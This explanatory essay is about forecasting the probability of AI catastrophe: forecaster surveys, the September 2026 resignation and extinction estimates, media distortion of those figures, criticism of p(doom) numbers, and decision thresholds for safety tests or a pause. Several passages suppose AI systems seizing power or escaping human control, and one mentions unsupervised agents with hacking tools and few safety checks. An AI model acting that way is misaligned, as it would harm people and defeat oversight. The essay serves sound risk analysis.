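Even the revised forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. One question was about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

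Superforecasters expected faster progress but were no gloomier than experts. Nearly 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Fast progress would include AI that cures diseases as well as AI that seizes power.

### Were the risk estimates too low because the timelines were too slow?

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress. It follows that those who gave low estimates of AI risk because advanced AI seemed distant also underestimated the risk, though this doesn't follow for any who expected advanced AI but thought humans could control it.

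Suppose Maya and Tom both put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, and both think it can happen only if advanced AI arrives. Each gets 1% by multiplying the chance that such AI arrives by the chance of catastrophe if it does, but they use very different numbers.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2100 | 5% | 80% |
| Catastrophe, if advanced AI arrives | 20% | 1.25% |
| Overall | 1% | 1% |
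| Overall, once they are certain that advanced AI will arrive | 20% | 1.25% |

If Maya and Tom both became certain that advanced AI would be developed, her estimate would rise from 1% to 20%, and his from 1% to 1.25%. Someone who knew only their original estimates couldn't tell which of them had more reason to change their mind.

The 2022 tournament included people like Maya and people like Tom. Hadshar summarises the reasons its teams gave for low estimates. Some doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time, because larger models might stop improving or because earlier predictions of advanced AI had been poor. Others doubted that AI could kill everyone even if it tried, citing the logistics, the millions of people living in remote places, and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves. AI's high scores on mathematics tests weaken the doubts about timing but hardly affect the argument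 about remote places.

The survey after the tournament shows roughly how much timing mattered. Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. If all the risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, these figures imply that they gave its arrival about a 22.5% chance (0.225 ÷ 1). Their 1% is still half the 2% that the AI experts gave without assuming AGI by 2070, and a sixth of the 6% that the experts gave when they did assume it. A reader who thinks the superforecasters were badly wrong about timing can therefore use their 1%, but would need some other reason to adopt the experts' 6%.

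That 1% could still be too low for someone who now expects AGI around 2030. "By 2070" includes much later dates, and an earlier arrival leaves more years in which a catastrophe could happen before 2100. The superforecasters gave 3% when the deadline for extinction was 2200. An earlier arrival also leaves less time for alignment research and regulation, which could make AGI more dangerous. But very capable systems could also turn out to be easier to control than people feared, and then faster progress would go with lower risk.

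AI models' forecasts also suggest how much the speed of AI progress matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chance of various disasters. In September 2026, their median probability of AI causing the death of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. The institute then asked each model to assume faster progress than it expected, with AI capabilities in six months at the 75th percentile of its forecast. This raised the estimate by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%. Even faster progress would presumably raise it further.

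The models' longer-term forecasts also differed. For the same catastrophe by 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave a probability of 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, although both were among the most capable models available.

### Can near-term questions test judgements about control?

Deciding between Maya's 20% and Tom's 1.25% requires evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and few of the scored questions provide any. The AI Digest survey came closest when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. According to Epoch AI, many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with weapons of these kinds.

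This is weak evidence that forecasters can underestimate danger as well as speed. A single event that happens after being given a 30% chance does little to show bias, and respondents correctly thought that the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy would probably rise. The result is also of little use for judging whether AI systems would escape human control, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is still doing what its user wants.

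Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to such judgements either. The chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives is a conditional probability. Alexander reports that AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though human forecasters may not have the same weakness.

The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened under each condition. They can then measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses between ordinary questions and conditional ones, and between conditional questions and those about cause and effect. Researchers can't run this test to find how often AGI would end in catastrophe, but there would be little reason to trust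 a forecaster on that question if their accuracy collapsed even in the game.

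## Are the numbers firm enough to guide decisions?

In September 2026 a researcher's probability of human extinction became an issue in Congress. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry because of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him and gave a probability of extinction. Some lawmakers wanted to act immediately, while critics argued that nobody can know such a probability well enough to base a decision on it.

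### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon wrote on X that the people who make AI sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he thought the risk from existing models was low but worried about rapid advances and AI that improves itself.

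Coxon gave no probability. His word "could" fits 1% or 50%, and he was describing what other people believe. Hubinger gave an event, a deadline and a minimum probability. Hubinger's ten years end in 2036, whereas Coxon's decade ends by 2030 at the latest.

Several reports confused Coxon's warning with Hubinger's forecast or changed the details. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's name and date, although the summary under the headline kept them separate. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave Coxon Hubinger's deadline. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more than 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post that Newport quotes. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers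 seek new AI rules* (2026) replaced the deadline with "the not-too-distant future". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

Changing the date changes the probability considerably. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger would presumably put less of the risk in the early years, since he considers current models fairly safe.

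The event also changed when Solender (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* leaves out the last four words, so readers would think he meant only extinction.

### How people heard the number

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mainly timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026 and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. People also find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, whether it is true or false. The number of views is therefore no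 reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but they wanted different things. Solender reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill he had introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Moran called for prudent policymaking and wanted AI to flourish. President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, according to *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

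One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn the subject.

Newport read Hubinger's post as a confession that Anthropic was building a weapon of mass destruction and probably couldn't prevent an accident. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of programs that carry out a language model's suggestions for days at a time, with hacking tools, few safety checks and no supervision. He wants companies to stop building them, although he doubts they could become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. Hubinger was instead worried about systems much more capable than today's. Newport's title calls the forecast a threat, which it isn't, but his anger is easier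 to understand when the forecaster's employer is building the technology the forecast is about.

Others thought the post was a blunder, or a way to advertise how powerful Anthropic's models were. Axios notes that the company was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

### The case against using such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made their objection two years earlier, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, because governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree, such as a developer who wants to release a model openly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers or companies making the forecasts.

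Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting similar cases, known as a reference class. An insurer can predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI catastrophe, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

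A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid big enough to end civilisation hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. AI has no accepted theory of this kind. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it will match the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

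Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too close to zero to see on a chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

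They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million questions for the other to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

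Those totals are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck with the questions affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. A simpler test needs even fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen, with only a 5% chance that none will (0.99³⁰⁰). If none happens, the person's estimates were probably too high.

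Organisers could detect whether forecasters exaggerate the risk of rare events by asking them enough questions about such events. The lack of cases similar to AI takeover is a harder problem, because a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of dam failures may not exaggerate the risk of takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to discuss reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good principle for governments, but it doesn't make low estimates any more likely to be right.

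Policymakers may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their probability were about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

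### The objection in 2026

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert repeated part of this objection after Coxon's resignation. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he calls estimating the probability of annihilation useless and says that many employees of the leading AI companies are too out of touch to forecast well. Yet he describes the probability of complete extinction as "so low it isn't worth discussing", and considers AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats likely enough to be worth debating.

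Other people who distrust the numbers have estimates too. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that such figures are only gut feelings. According to Zeteo, he also said on the BBC's *Newsnight*, in the week of Coxon's post, that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable. Axios reports that Yann LeCun considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These positions are consistent, because someone can believe that every estimate is a guess and that some guesses are better than others.

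### Why people use them anyway

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because regulating AI and leaving it unregulated are both bets on whether the benefits of speed outweigh the harms. She would rather use the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. But she thinks a worrying estimate should usually lead to urgent analysis of the problem rather than action based on the exact figure. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mainly about whether a rough number is better than none.

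Numbers also make a view easier to criticise. Lambert gives Hubinger credit for specifying that he meant the death of all humans. A critic can ask Hubinger why he says 10% and not 1%, and can ask in 2030 whether the number has changed. "So low it isn't worth discussing" is much harder to argue with, because it could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. The story about Khan also supports this reply. If she had called herself a techno-optimist without giving a number, most people would have assumed that she thought catastrophe very unlikely.

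Great uncertainty is also a poor reason to act as if there were no risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they consider them unnecessary and likely to make the danger worse. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on AI Snake Oil, which also carried the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He agreed that policies should suit a range of estimates, but thought they should also work well if the risk is high. He was equally unsure that restricting AI would be right.

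Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs a reason people can accept before it restricts them. But people who might be killed by someone else's AI system could also demand such a reason for having to live with that risk.

### Giving a range

Giving a range, such as 2% to 30%, can help avoid false precision. The speaker should explain whether the range describes disagreement among experts or one person's uncertainty. Bates preferred to show a whole distribution of possible risks for this reason.

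A range such as "between 0.001% and 99%" may be honest, but it is useless because it rules out almost nothing. A decision-maker may also need to know which parts of a range are more plausible. Someone who thinks that 2% and 30% are equally likely to be right should act as if the probability were 16%, at least if they must decide now. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't justify giving the two figures any weights needs another rule for choosing, such as avoiding whichever mistake would be worse.

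### Starting from the decision

It is often easier to begin with the choice and ask how high the probability would have to be to change it. Suppose an action costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the action would remove a share r of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the action, the expected benefit is p × r × L. The action is worth taking if

p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and a government is considering two policies separately. Compulsory safety tests would cause a loss of 5 units and remove a tenth of the risk. A long pause in AI development would cause a loss of 500 units, mostly by delaying new medicines and other benefits, and remove half of the risk.

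| | Safety tests | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 500 |
| Share of the risk removed | 10% | 50% |
| Threshold | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 2% | 20 | 100 |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 30% | 300 | 1,500 |
| Worth it at 2%? | Yes | No |
| Worth it at 30%? | Yes | Yes |

Someone who says 2% and someone who says 30% should both support the tests, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. They do need to settle it to agree on the pause, because the 10% threshold lies between their estimates.

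The tests could be worthwhile even for someone with an estimate below 0.5%. If they also exposed ordinary security flaws, and fixing those saved 6 units, the tests would be worth running even if they prevented no catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes a similar view among security experts, who think that incidents already on record justify tighter oversight. The anonymous Democrat who rejected Coxon's warning also didn't need a high p(doom) to want a select committee.

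### When the probability isn't the main disagreement

People who agree on the probability can still disagree about what an action would achieve. Coxon and Hubinger both consider the danger serious, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. If they are right, one company's pause might remove only 1% of the risk. At the same cost of 500 units, the probability needed to justify that pause would be 500%, which is impossible. A pause by every company could still be worthwhile, and Coxon called for a coordinated slowdown.

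Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk, which would make r negative. In that case, the higher someone's p(doom), the more strongly they should oppose restrictions. Their main disagreement with Sanders is about whether restrictions would increase or reduce the risk, so arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 20% wouldn't resolve it.

The threshold also depends on how much people value avoiding a catastrophe. If someone cares so much about future generations that they put the loss at 1,000,000 units instead of 10,000, the threshold for the pause falls from 10% to 0.1%, so they should support it at a probability of 2%. If they consider extinction infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and any reduction in the risk would justify any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes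 it rational to believe in God. Most people would probably reject infinite values for that reason, but doing so doesn't justify ignoring a probability of 10%.

It can also be hard to say what the probability would be without the action. A reader of Normal Tech gave the example of an asteroid that astronomers would certainly deflect. The chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection for that reason. Forecasters can estimate what an asteroid would do if nobody intervened, but this is much harder with AI because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making them useful.

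### When the range crosses the threshold

Suppose a government gives equal weight to 2% and 30%, and has to decide about the pause now. The pause produces a net gain of 1,000 units if the risk is 30% and a net loss of 400 if it is 2%. The average is a gain of 300, so the government should pause. It would also pause if it didn't weight the estimates and only wanted to avoid the larger mistake, because wrongly refusing to pause would lose 1,000 units and wrongly pausing would lose 400.

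If the government could first find out which estimate was right, it would pause only when the risk was 30%. The average gain would then be 500 units (half of 1,000), so the information is worth up to 200 units. This assumes the answer would come early enough for the pause to work just as well.

A government could also prepare for a pause without starting one, for example by agreeing with other countries on how to verify it. Suppose the preparations cost 20 units. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might still support preparing if they saw a 5% chance that new evidence would raise their estimate to 30%. A pause would then gain 1,000 units, and a 5% chance of that gain makes being ready worth about 50 units now. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 petition asked for something similar.
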